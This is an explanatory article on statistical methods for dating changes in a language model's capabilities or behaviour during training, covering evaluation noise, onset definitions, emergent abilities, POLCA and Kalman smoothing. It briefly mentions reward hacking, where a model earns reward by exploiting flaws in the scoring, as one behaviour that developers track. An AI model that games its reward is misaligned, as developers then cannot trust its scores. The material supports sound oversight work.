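# Detecting when a model's capability or behaviour changes during training

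## Evaluation series during training and their noise

Training a large language model means making many thousands of small updates to its weights, the numbers that determine what it outputs. In pretraining, the updates train the model to predict the next piece of text in a large corpus. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and the updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Each checkpoint is a complete model, so anyone who has it can test it. An evaluation series is the list of scores, in training order, from testing successive checkpoints on the same questions.

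Checkpoints are rarely spaced evenly. For the Pythia models, a public family with many saved checkpoints, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, then 1,000 and 3,000, and one checkpoint every 10,000 steps from 13,000 onwards. Changes in the first thousand steps can therefore be located between closely spaced checkpoints, but a change late in the run could have happened anywhere in a 10,000-step gap. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) also samples densely at first and sparsely later, but it assigns each detected change to a single checkpoint, which makes the timing look more precise than the spacing allows.

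Knowing when a model changed during training helps a developer respond to the change. If a dangerous capability or a bad habit appears, the developer may want to stop the run or go back to the last checkpoint without it. The date also narrows the search for a cause, since the likely causes are the data the model saw, or the reward it received, shortly before the change. Which step counts as the start, or onset, depends on the definition. Scores move up and down even when nothing of interest has happened, and the size of that movement limits how precisely anyone can date a change.

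### Sampling noise

A test has a finite number of questions, so luck affects the score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as random draws from a much larger pool. If the model's success rate over the pool is p and the test has n independent questions, each marked right or wrong, the score has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At a success rate of 20% on 100 questions, the standard error is 4 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many questions. The formula underestimates the error when questions come in groups, such as several about one passage. On the reading test DROP, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the groups, against 0.44 without.

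Two kinds of luck hide in that one number. Write x for the model's chance of answering a particular question correctly. Then the variance of the score splits into

[Var(x) + E(x(1 − x))]/n,

where the first term comes from which questions the test happens to contain and the second from which answers the model happens to give. Asking every question K times divides the second term by K and leaves the first alone. In Miller's worked example, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, the terms are 1/12 and 1/6. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

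Every checkpoint in a training run is tested on the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers the whole curve but adds little to its variation between checkpoints. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a training curve therefore shows only the noise from the model's answers. The full formula also includes the noise from the choice of questions, so it overstates this variation unless all the questions are equally hard. A smooth curve doesn't prove that the test measures the wider skill precisely, because the curve doesn't show the error from the choice of questions.

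Using the same questions each time also makes comparisons between checkpoints more precise. For two checkpoints A and B, the variance of the difference in scores is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), and the covariance is positive when both tend to get the same questions right. Suppose A gets 20 of 100 questions right and B gets 25. If the two scores are treated as independent, the difference of 5 points has a standard error of 5.9 points. If we instead compare the answers question by question, and 7 went from wrong to right, 2 went from right to wrong and 91 stayed the same, the standard error is 3.0 points.

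Repeated answers and paired questions work best together. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest significant difference between two models at 11 points with unpaired scores, 8 with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 with pairing plus averaging over many answers. Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The unpaired comparison found no significant difference between the runs. Pairing gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96, and averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

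Reinforcement learning often relies on much smaller tests, where most of the noise comes from chance variation in the model's answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the worst cases on AIME'24 (30 competition problems) and AMC'23 (40). The upper figure is implausibly high for a standard deviation, since 30 independent right-or-wrong answers allow at most 9.1 points. It may be the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Even 5 points would hide most changes between neighbouring checkpoints. The noise is much smaller with 32 answers per question. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) re-tested fixed checkpoints this way and found noise of 0.7 to 1.2 points on the 30 AIME problems and 0.2 to 0.8 on 83 AMC problems. These figures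 come from re-testing the same weights, so they exclude changes in the model itself between checkpoints.

### Between-checkpoint noise

A model's abilities can fluctuate as training updates its weights. One batch of text can make the model a little worse at a test until a later batch undoes the damage. With more questions, the test measures such a dip more accurately but does not remove it.

The most detailed measurements come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that publishes its OLMo models together with their checkpoints. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, compared four ways of measuring noise from training: the spread between runs with different starting weights, the spread between runs with different data order, the step-to-step variation along a whole run, and the standard deviation of the last few checkpoints of one run. They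 trained 20 models of one billion parameters to do it. Benchmarks that were noisy on one measure tended to be noisy on the others. The last and cheapest measure tracked the other three with R² values of 0.82, 0.86 and 0.95, so the team adopted it, divided by the mean score to make tests comparable. (It will also count a real trend over those last checkpoints as noise, if there is one.)

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, scores within the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter run covered a range of 1.7 points. The relative noise differs enormously between tests:

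| Test | 1B model | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.021 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| AutoBencher (machine-written questions) | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| HumanEval | 0.124 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.037 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.153 | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.024 |

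*Standard deviation over the last 30 checkpoints, divided by the mean score, for the OLMo 2 models; from Heineman and colleagues.*

These numbers combine chance variation in the answers with real changes in the model, and Heineman and colleagues do not separate the two. Their reported prediction errors imply that the 13B model scores about 32% on HumanEval and 52% on AutoBencher. At that HumanEval score, the table gives a standard deviation of about 2 points, while the sampling formula gives 3.6. A smaller observed value is expected when the questions are fixed, and averaging over several attempts per problem, if the team did that, would also reduce it. AutoBencher has about 33,000 questions, enough to reduce sampling noise to 0.3 points, but its scores still vary by about 0.7 points, so most of that variation has to come from the model.

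This fits the experiment that varied the size of the tests. All six benchmarks improved with more questions up to roughly 1,000, and then some stopped improving. AutoBencher, the largest, had the noisiest checkpoints.

Averaging scores over several checkpoints reduces the part of the noise that adding more questions cannot. If the noise is independent from one checkpoint to the next, averaging k scores divides its standard deviation by √k, so five checkpoints cut it by more than half. Heineman and colleagues tested whether averaging brings the ranking of 25 training corpora by small models' scores closer to the ranking by larger models' scores. For an average over 30 tasks, using the mean of the last five checkpoints at both sizes raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 62% to 77% with ordinary accuracy-type scores. With bits-per-byte, a smoother measure based on the probability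 that the model gives to the correct answer, the share rose by 2.4 points, to 71%. Most single tasks moved by about two points or less, some in the wrong direction, and one multi-task average fell from 62% to 50%. Averaging also lowered the error of predictions for the 13B model on 20 of 30 tasks. The evidence favours averaging on the whole, but the 15-point gain should not be taken as typical. Averaging also blurs any change that happens within the averaged checkpoints, which matters little when ranking corpora but a great deal when trying to date the change.

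A single checkpoint can mislead more on some tests than on others. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared the effect of a training method at step 10,000 with its average effect over steps 5,000 to 10,000, for 12 combinations of model and data. The sign of the effect differed between the two measures for half of the combinations on BLiMP, a test of grammar, but for none on ordinary downstream tasks. In one BLiMP case, the method showed a gain of 2.93 points at step 10,000 but an average loss of 0.28, and only two of the six checkpoints favoured it.

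Choosing better questions also reduces the noise in a series. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, followed six pretraining runs through 61 to 94 checkpoints each. They measured noise by adding up the absolute changes between consecutive checkpoints and dividing by the net change over the run, so a steadily rising curve would have a ratio near 1. With an existing method that picks 50 questions per test, the ratio was 19.1. It fell to 6.5 when they selected 50 questions to suit each checkpoint's current ability and scored the answers on an ability scale that accounts for question difficulty. However, different checkpoints then answer different questions, so they can't be paired question by question, and the comparison relies on difficulty estimates taken from other models.

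### Differences between runs

A random seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing only the seed can change the result a lot. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times with different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, about three times what the sampling formula gives. They had spent weeks interpreting smaller differences than this between recipes. By their calculation, even their largest apparent effect, 6.3 points, would need about 11 runs of each recipe to confirm. Three runs, one of which collapsed, are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, but they are enough to show that comparing recipes on one run each is unreliable.

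Other measurements are less noisy. *ReScraper* (2026) pretrained a 400-million-parameter model five times on each of two corpora. The mean scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004, and the worst run on the better corpus beat the best run on the other. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated only the last tenth of a run on three separate sets of data. Scores on ARC-Easy ranged from 73.8 to 75.1, while the average over ten tasks had a standard deviation of 0.1. At academic scale, however, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences between seeds on several benchmarks, even with the data order fixed.

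The seed is fixed within a run, so variation between seeds does not add jitter to the series, but it matters when generalising to other runs. A jump at step 40,000 in one run is weak evidence that the training recipe produces a jump there, because a second run with a different seed may show it at another step or not at all.

### Changes in the test

A new prompt format, a repaired tool or a different version of the grader can suddenly shift the score for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Unlike the noise above, this shift persists, as a real change would.

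Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, found that a change of reviewers distorted the scores of a deployed agent that conducts job interviews. One reviewer rated recordings alone until 21 May, when a second joined and took over roughly half of every batch. The second was stricter by 0.79 standard deviations, so his arrival alone lowered the average by about 0.4 and made a real improvement of 0.53 between March and August look flat. Zhang and Esposito could recover the improvement because both reviewers had scored the same batches for a while, which showed how much stricter the second was. This is a working paper about one product and not about a training run, but updating an automated grader halfway through a run creates the same problem. The shift is easier to measure in training, because developers can retest a few saved checkpoints under the new set-up.

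A score can also move because the model has picked up a new answering habit. In the Greek experiment, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that one model labelled "True" from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "Unknown" instead. Its results on the other two classes did not move. Kirouane and Petrocheilos read this as a shift in the model's default answer, not a loss of reasoning ability. The collapsed run also left out the requested final answer line 41% of the time, against 10% and 3% in the other two runs. An alarm would be correct in these cases because behaviour did change, but it would be wrong to describe the change as a loss of the ability to reason.

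### A running example

A simple artificial series allows a comparison of methods on equal terms. A developer saves 100 checkpoints and tests each on the same 100 questions, with one answer per question. All the questions are equally hard, so the sampling formula applies in full even though the questions never change. The true success rate is 0.20 for the first 60 checkpoints and 0.25 for the remaining 40.

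The sampling noise has a standard deviation of √(0.20 × 0.80/100) = 0.04, and the between-checkpoint noise is set at 0.03. The two sources are independent, so their variances add. The total standard deviation is √(0.04² + 0.03²) = 0.05, which is exactly the size of the jump.

This change is hard to see by eye. If the noise is roughly normal, about 16% of the scores before the change will be at or above 0.25, the new average, and a randomly chosen checkpoint from before the change will outscore one from after it about 24% of the time. Yet the averages before and after differ by nearly five standard errors, so the change is clear to anyone who already knows where to split the series. Using 400 questions per checkpoint would reduce the total noise to 0.036, but no number of questions would bring it below 0.03.

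The example treats the noise as constant and as independent from one checkpoint to the next. The noise is nearly constant here, since at a success rate of 0.25 the total is 0.053 instead of 0.05. Independence is more doubtful. Heineman and colleagues also assume it, along with normally distributed scores, to work out how many checkpoints a noise estimate needs. Their assumptions work well enough for most of their tests but fail on MMLU with the 7B model, where estimates from 5 or 10 checkpoints almost never came within 20% of the value from all 30. A single outlying checkpoint would produce this pattern. Slow drift is a separate problem because it makes neighbouring scores similar, so an average of five carries less information than it would if the scores were independent.

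## What counts as an onset

In the running example, the success rate jumps from one level to another between two neighbouring checkpoints, so the change has one obvious date. Real changes are often harder to date. A skill may improve over tens of thousands of steps, appear at a few checkpoints and vanish, or last for half the run and then fade. Researchers define onset in several ways, and their definitions can give dates that are far apart for changes like these.

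### Four definitions and four curves

Write m(t) for the underlying success rate at checkpoint t, leaving out both sampling noise and between-checkpoint noise. The main definitions are:

- First departure from the baseline: the smallest t at which m(t) differs from its early level by more than a tolerance δ.
- First crossing of a fixed threshold: the smallest t at which m(t) reaches a level c that someone chose in advance.
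- Steepest rise: the t at which m(t) − m(t − 1) is largest. If the spacing of checkpoints varies, we divide the difference by the number of training steps between them.
- Changepoint: a date in a statistical model of the series. The simplest model has one mean up to checkpoint k and another from k + 1 onwards. The best k is the one that minimises the sum of squared distances between the scores and these two means, and the changepoint is then k + 1.

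Defining onset as a departure from the starting level requires a tolerance, because a smooth curve is already moving slightly at the start. A threshold makes most sense when a particular level matters, such as the success rate at which a skill becomes dangerous. Research on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, uses both a threshold of hacking in half of all attempts and a purpose-built onset rule.

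Four noise-free curves illustrate how far the dates differ. Each has 100 checkpoints, starts at 0.20 and reaches 0.60, with δ = 0.05 and c = 0.50. The S-curve, m(t) = 0.20 + 0.40/(1 + e^(−(t − 60.5)/8)), is halfway up at t = 60.5, where the step happens.

| Curve | First departure | Crossing of 0.50 | Steepest rise | Changepoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden step at 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Slow S-curve | 45 | 70 | 61 | 60 |
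| Spike from 40 to 42 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 43 |
| Gained at 21, lost at 61 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 61 |

*Onset, as a checkpoint number, under each definition.*

On the S-curve, the onset dates span a quarter of the run, and none of them is wrong. The onset also depends on the constants. A threshold of 0.30 puts it at checkpoint 52, a threshold of 0.55 puts it at checkpoint 77, and a threshold of 0.65 gives no onset.

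Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, use a relative of the steepest rise. They look for the greatest acceleration, which is the t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

where f is the curve and Δ a fixed number of steps. On the S-curve with Δ = 5 this gives checkpoint 50, well before the steepest point. The formula finds the start of a rise. A loss falls as the model learns, and on a falling curve the same formula finds the place where the drop levels off, so anyone looking for the start of a drop has to flip the sign.

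A changepoint model that allows too few changes can miss real ones, as the spike and the lost skill show. For the spike, the one-step model places the change at checkpoint 43, when the score has just returned to normal. That split reduces the squared error by only 4%, so a method that penalizes each changepoint would probably report none. For the lost skill, the model finds the loss at 61 but misses the gain at 21, because a split at 61 puts only the 20 early low scores on the wrong side. A model that allows two changes gets both curves right.

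Whether a spike should count as an onset depends on the purpose. A developer worried about a dangerous behaviour will want to know about it even if it appears at only three checkpoints. Someone who wants to know when a lasting skill emerged can require the score to stay above the threshold for, say, five checkpoints in a row. This excludes the spike but delays confirmation of a lasting change by four checkpoints.

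Models sometimes lose skills during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes small models that learn to use examples in the prompt and later stop doing so, while their training loss is still falling. The survey also covers a study of a million individual tokens (the words and word pieces that a language model reads and writes) across five pretraining runs. The study recorded when the models first learned each token and how likely the loss on that token was to rise again.

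### Dates that depend on the future

Nothing later in the run can change the date of a departure or a threshold crossing, so both definitions work during training, although noise makes them harder to apply to observed scores. In the running example, the true rate never reaches 0.30, but if the noise is normally distributed, then in about three runs out of four it will push at least one score to 0.30 before the change.

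Only later checkpoints can show where the rise was steepest. The S-curve keeps getting steeper until checkpoint 61, so up to that point the latest interval is always the steepest so far. Noise is a bigger problem here than for the other definitions. In the running example, the difference between two neighbouring scores has a standard deviation of 0.07, more than the jump of 0.05, so the largest rise in the raw scores will nearly always be somewhere other than the curve's steepest interval.

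A developer can compute the changepoint, meaning the best split so far, at any time during training, but should expect it to move as more data come in. In the S-curve series, the best split is at checkpoint 54 using data up to checkpoint 70, and at checkpoint 60 using all 100 checkpoints.

### Jumps made by the metric

An abrupt rise in a score doesn't have to mean an abrupt change in the model. Suppose that an answer consists of ten tokens and earns a point only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the expected score is p¹⁰:

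| Accuracy per token | Share of answers fully right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 per token raises the score by 11 points. The next 15 points of per-token accuracy raise it by 49.

The choice between per-token accuracy and an all-or-nothing score has a large effect on the onset. Suppose per-token accuracy, p, starts at 0.505 and rises steadily by half a percentage point at every checkpoint. It is more than 5 points above its starting value by checkpoint 12. The all-or-nothing score for a ten-token answer, which is p¹⁰ if errors are independent, doesn't rise that far until checkpoint 49. It crosses 0.50 at checkpoint 87 and is steepest at the very end. In a real model the errors are not independent. If they tend to fall in the same answers, more answers are fully right than p¹⁰ predicts and the jump is gentler.

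Any pass mark can have this effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the general case as P(Z > τ), where Z is a continuous score that the test doesn't show and τ is the pass mark. The less Z varies, the sharper the jump looks. If the questions are about equally hard, their scores pass the mark at nearly the same time and the average rises suddenly, but if their difficulty varies widely, the scores pass one by one and the average rises slowly.

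### The dispute over emergent abilities

The argument about such jumps began with models of different sizes, not with checkpoints of one model. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In their graphs, performance stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above that level. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters could barely add or subtract three-digit numbers, and LaMDA, a Google model, needed 68 billion to do better. PaLM with 540 billion parameters was the first model to succeed on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. The next smaller PaLM had 62 billion parameters and used about a tenth of the training compute, so the graph can't show how sudden the improvement was.

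Wei and colleagues had already written that exact matching may make gradual improvement look like emergence. On six tasks, they found that the loss improved among small models whose scores were still flat. But they considered exact matching "at best an incomplete explanation" of emergence, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the objection into predictions and tested them. They assumed that loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, so per-token accuracy p rises smoothly, and that a correct answer requires L correct tokens. Accuracy on the test is then roughly p to the power L, which curves upward as p rises, as in the ten-token example. The number of wrong tokens is roughly L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises.

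Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic with four GPT-3 models of 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Exact-match accuracy on four- and five-digit answers showed the familiar jump. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of token edits needed to correct them, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions, and then even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. The apparent zero had come partly from a test too small to register rare successes. For example, a ten-token task with p = 0.60 has an expected score of 0.6%, so a test of 100 questions will show no correct answer more than half the time. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a later method, PassUntil, that measures such small chances of success for each problem.

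"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which researchers had reported many emergent abilities. Over 92% of the reported cases used one of two metrics, exact string match or multiple-choice grade. The paper then takes multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump and rescores them by the squared error of the model's probabilities, which makes the jumps disappear. The rescoring is stronger evidence than the 92% figure, which is hard to interpret without knowing how often tasks use each metric. It also shows that the choice of metric can produce jumps in classification tasks, because a multiple-choice grade flips from 0 to 1 when the probability of the right option moves from just below that of its closest rival to just above it.

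Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some earlier claims of emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that language models can't have such abilities. Researchers have since found cases that their explanation doesn't cover. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that abilities appear when the pretraining loss falls to a threshold, and that the threshold is still there under continuous metrics. They propose to call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition is easy to apply to checkpoints, because the loss falls during a run.

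*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked several continuous measures during a training run, including word length, vocabulary and the spread of word counts, and found breaks in them at the same time. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be, because a change in vocabulary also changes word lengths and counts. Barez and colleagues, drawing on other studies, conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. They consider it still an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal workings.

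### All-or-nothing tasks

A jump that comes entirely from the metric may still matter, because in many tasks a nearly correct result is worthless. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a ten-step attack on a computer system may fail if any step fails. If the model's reliability at each step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the whole attack's chance of success rises from about one in nine to three in five. The attack becomes more than five times as likely to succeed, even though nothing sudden happened inside the model.

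Jason Wei argues in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that for arithmetic, only the right answer matters. In his reply to critics, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, he says the metric argument is worth discussing but is not a convincing refutation. Koyejo responds that partial credit captures a real difference between wrong answers. For 100 + 278, 376 is a much better answer than −9.34, and a metric that scores both as zero discards that information.

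In the same article, Tianshi Li of Northeastern University says that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will jump, or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable. The prediction is easy in the ten-token example because we know that the exponent is ten and that the errors are independent. For a real task, we may not know how many steps are critical or which errors occur together.

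Wei's side has the better argument about when to stop a run. The developer cares about whether the model can complete the task, so the decision should rest on the all-or-nothing score. That score is misleading for finding a cause, however. If per-token accuracy was improving steadily, the data just before the score crossed 0.50 at checkpoint 87 were no more important than the data at checkpoint 20, and anyone who starts searching from the jump will look in the wrong place. The per-token score also gives earlier warning.

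Partial credit can also mislead, by understating the effect of learning a new rule. A model that adds long numbers without carrying will still get many digits right. If it then learns to carry, exact-match accuracy jumps, while per-digit accuracy rises much less.

### Changes hidden by an average

An average can turn a series of sudden changes into a smooth curve. If a model learns to answer 100 questions abruptly, one per checkpoint, its average score on them rises in a straight line. Most skills affect the loss on only a small part of the training text, so a large change in one may be invisible in the overall loss.

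Kangaslahti and colleagues designed POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation) to recover such changes. It tracks the loss on each token separately rather than averaging over the data, then divides the change in each token's loss among the directions in which the weights moved. This assumes that learning a particular skill moves the weights in a particular direction.

For a token x and a direction b, the share of the loss change between two checkpoints is approximately

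(slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance the weights moved along b),

plus a small correction for curvature. Adding up these shares over the run gives one loss curve for every token and direction. The directions are those in which the average loss curves most sharply, recomputed at intervals during training. For each direction, a clustering program groups tokens whose curves have similar shapes. If a group drops together, its tokens may depend on the same skill.

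The main test used a small model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. The researchers knew which digits of the answer required a carry. Clustering on the ordinary loss separated the digit positions fairly well but did not separate the tokens that involved a carry from those that didn't. In its best cluster, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, which is close to chance because about half of the tens and hundreds digits require one. In POLCA's best cluster, 97% of the tokens involved a carry, and the cluster contained 74% of all carry tokens, excluding those set aside as outliers.

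Picking the best cluster favours methods that produce many clusters, and POLCA had up to 50 directions to choose from. But an older method that splits the loss by individual weights also had 50 tries, and its best was 79%. Random directions reached 90%, so most of the gain comes from splitting the loss at all, not from choosing the directions carefully.

The choice of directions matters more for late changes. The ordinary loss was flat after about step 1,000. When breakthroughs are dated by greatest acceleration, 35.5% of POLCA's clusters had one after that point, compared with 3.1% with random directions and none with the ordinary loss. If Kangaslahti and colleagues applied their formula to the falling curves as printed, this measure marks the end of a drop, so some of these drops may have begun before step 1,000.

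The researchers also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. POLCA found groups such as commas after a parenthetical phrase and noun phrases that rename the noun before them. Some of these groups had sudden drops while their ordinary loss stayed smooth. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic results because English has no answer key and the researchers chose the final labels by hand after looking at typical examples.

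POLCA can be used only after training ends, because it keeps only the directions and tokens whose loss fell over the whole run. It also requires the weights and closely spaced checkpoints. On the arithmetic model, the team measured the loss at least every 20 steps, far more often than most developers save checkpoints of a large model.

### Random onsets in the Pythia models

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) dates when individual skills appear in the public Pythia models. It covers five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs of each size from different random starting weights. Each run has 154 checkpoints, with the later ones 1,000 steps apart.

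The researchers test for a skill with a single prompt that has one correct next token. In the copying task, for example, the prompt contains a string of numbers and then the same string without its last number. A run has the skill if the correct token is the model's top prediction at the final checkpoint. The onset is the first checkpoint at which the correct token is the top prediction, and the researchers date it halfway between that checkpoint and the one before. The probability threshold varies because the correct token has to be more probable than any other token, which may require a probability of 0.2 at one checkpoint and 0.5 at another. In a separate experiment on artificial data, they used a fixed threshold and recorded the first step at which the loss fell below 1.3.

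If a model never loses a skill once it has learned it, there is no need to test every checkpoint. Baherwani and colleagues test the middle checkpoint. If the model's top prediction is right, the onset is there or earlier, and if it is wrong, the onset is later. Repeating this on the remaining half finds the onset in about eight tests instead of 154. But if a model has the skill from checkpoint 40 to 60, loses it, and regains it for good at 100, the model fails at checkpoint 77, so the search covers only later checkpoints and reports 100. A skill that is gone by the end of the run doesn't count as emergent. Baherwani and colleagues report checking that models did not revert on their tasks, but the token study in Barez and colleagues' survey suggests that others shouldn't assume this.

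All ten models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned the copying prompt, but at widely varying points in training. Among the smaller models, some runs learned it and others never did, although only the random start differed. Larger models learned earlier on average. For a run that never succeeded, we know only that the onset would have come after step 143,000, if at all. Leaving such runs out of the average makes small models look faster than they are, so the larger models' advantage may be greater than it appears.

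Onsets also varied between prompts for the same task, so Baherwani and colleagues used one prompt at a time for their main results. When they kept only the 410-million-parameter runs that could copy on every prompt they tried, seven of the ten remained. The other three had passed on the main prompt but apparently failed on another. An onset measured with one prompt is therefore the point when the model starts getting that prompt right, and it may acquire the wider skill earlier or later.

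The probability of the correct token can rise sharply even when a model improves steadily. If the log-odds of that token rise evenly from −4 to 4, its probability goes from 0.02 through 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88 to 0.98, which looks like a jump on a linear scale. Baherwani and colleagues present their results as evidence against a pure metric explanation because this probability, a continuous measure, also jumps. A plot of the log-odds would show whether the underlying change was sudden.

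The evidence from inside the models is more convincing. Attention heads are the parts of the network that control which earlier tokens influence a prediction. Between the last checkpoint without the copying skill and the first one with it, some heads shifted from almost even attention to concentrating on the tokens needed for copying. Transplanting the later attention patterns of 16 heads into the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the missing performance. These are elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and larger models may learn complex skills differently. For the copying skill, at least, the change seems to be in the model itself, though when it occurs can vary considerably between runs.

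## Estimates from past scores and estimates that use later scores

The definitions of onset apply to the underlying success rate m(t), but a developer has only noisy scores. In the running example, the noise has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, as large as the jump, so a useful estimate of m(t) has to combine several scores. An estimate for checkpoint t is causal if it uses only scores up to t ("causal" here refers only to timing). During a run, any estimate for the newest checkpoint must be causal. Once later scores exist, a noncausal smoother can use them too.

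*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) treats the standard methods of both kinds as weighted averages of the scores. In this treatment, the methods differ only in their weights, which determine how much noise is left in the estimate and how it behaves around a jump.

### Averages of past scores

The simplest causal estimate is the trailing mean, the average of the latest few scores. Averaging nine scores divides the noise by √9 = 3, which in the running example reduces it from 5 points to 1.7. However, the trailing mean lags behind changes. At checkpoint 61, the first after the jump, eight of the nine scores are from before it, so on average the mean has moved by only a ninth of the jump. It passes the halfway point at checkpoint 65 and reaches the new level at checkpoint 69.

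A score counts fully until it leaves the window and then not at all. After one unusually high score, the trailing mean will therefore drop nine checkpoints later, whatever the model is doing by then. An exponentially weighted average avoids this by letting old scores fade. It updates the previous estimate a(t − 1) with the new score y(t):

a(t) = (1 − K) a(t − 1) + K y(t).

With K = 0.2, a new score of 0.30 moves an estimate of 0.20 to 0.22. The newest score has weight K, the one before it K(1 − K), then K(1 − K)², and so on. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models* (2024) gives the half-life of a score's weight as −log 2/log(1 − K), which is 3.1 checkpoints for K = 0.2.

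Once the average has been running for a while, its noise variance is K/(2 − K) times that of a single score. For K = 0.2 this is one ninth, so the noise is 1.7 points, the same as for the trailing mean of 9. After j changed checkpoints, the average has covered 1 − (1 − K)^j of the jump, which is 20%, 36%, 49% and 59% for the first four. It passes halfway at checkpoint 64, one checkpoint before the trailing mean, but has covered only 87% by checkpoint 69.

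K is a weight per checkpoint, so its effect depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026), a paper on estimating the changing rate of random events, converts K into a timescale of −Δt/ln(1 − K), where Δt is the time between observations. With K = 0.2 and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the timescale is about 4,500 training steps. If the developer starts saving checkpoints every 500 steps and leaves K at 0.2, the timescale halves. Keeping it the same would require K = 0.106.

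Smoothing also makes neighbouring values more alike. Two consecutive trailing means of 9 share eight scores, so when nothing has changed their errors have a correlation of 8/9, compared with 0.8 for the exponential average. Several smoothed values in a row above the old level are therefore much weaker evidence of a change than as many raw scores would be, since one or two scores that are high by chance can raise them all.

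### The Kalman filter

Nothing in the exponential average tells us what K should be. The Kalman filter works it out from two quantities: the noise in the scores and the speed at which the true level moves. The simplest version assumes a level that drifts at random. In the notation used here, the model that *Expected Kullback-Leibler-based characterizations of score-driven updates* (2024) sets out is

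y(t) = m(t) + e(t),

m(t + 1) = m(t) + u(t),

where the noise e(t) has variance R and the drift u(t) has variance qR. Both are normally distributed and independent over time. The level is as likely to drift down as up.

The filter keeps an estimate of the level and a variance for its error. Suppose that, before the next score arrives, the error variance is P times the noise variance. The filter then goes through a cycle:

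1. It sets the weight K = P/(P + 1), so a score counts for more when the current estimate is uncertain.
2. It moves the estimate towards the score by a fraction K of the difference. The error variance falls to K times the noise variance.
3. It adds the drift variance, because the level may move before the next checkpoint. The new P is K + q.

After enough checkpoints the cycle repeats itself. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) gives the conditions for this steady state as K = P/(P + 1) and P = K + q. The first can be rewritten as P = K/(1 − K), and putting that into the second gives

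q = K²/(1 − K).

From then on, the filter is an exponential average with weight K. A weight of 0.2 corresponds to q = 0.05, or drift with a standard deviation of 1.1 points per checkpoint in the running example. In each cycle, the error variance P starts at 0.25, the new score reduces it to 0.20, and drift raises it back to 0.25.

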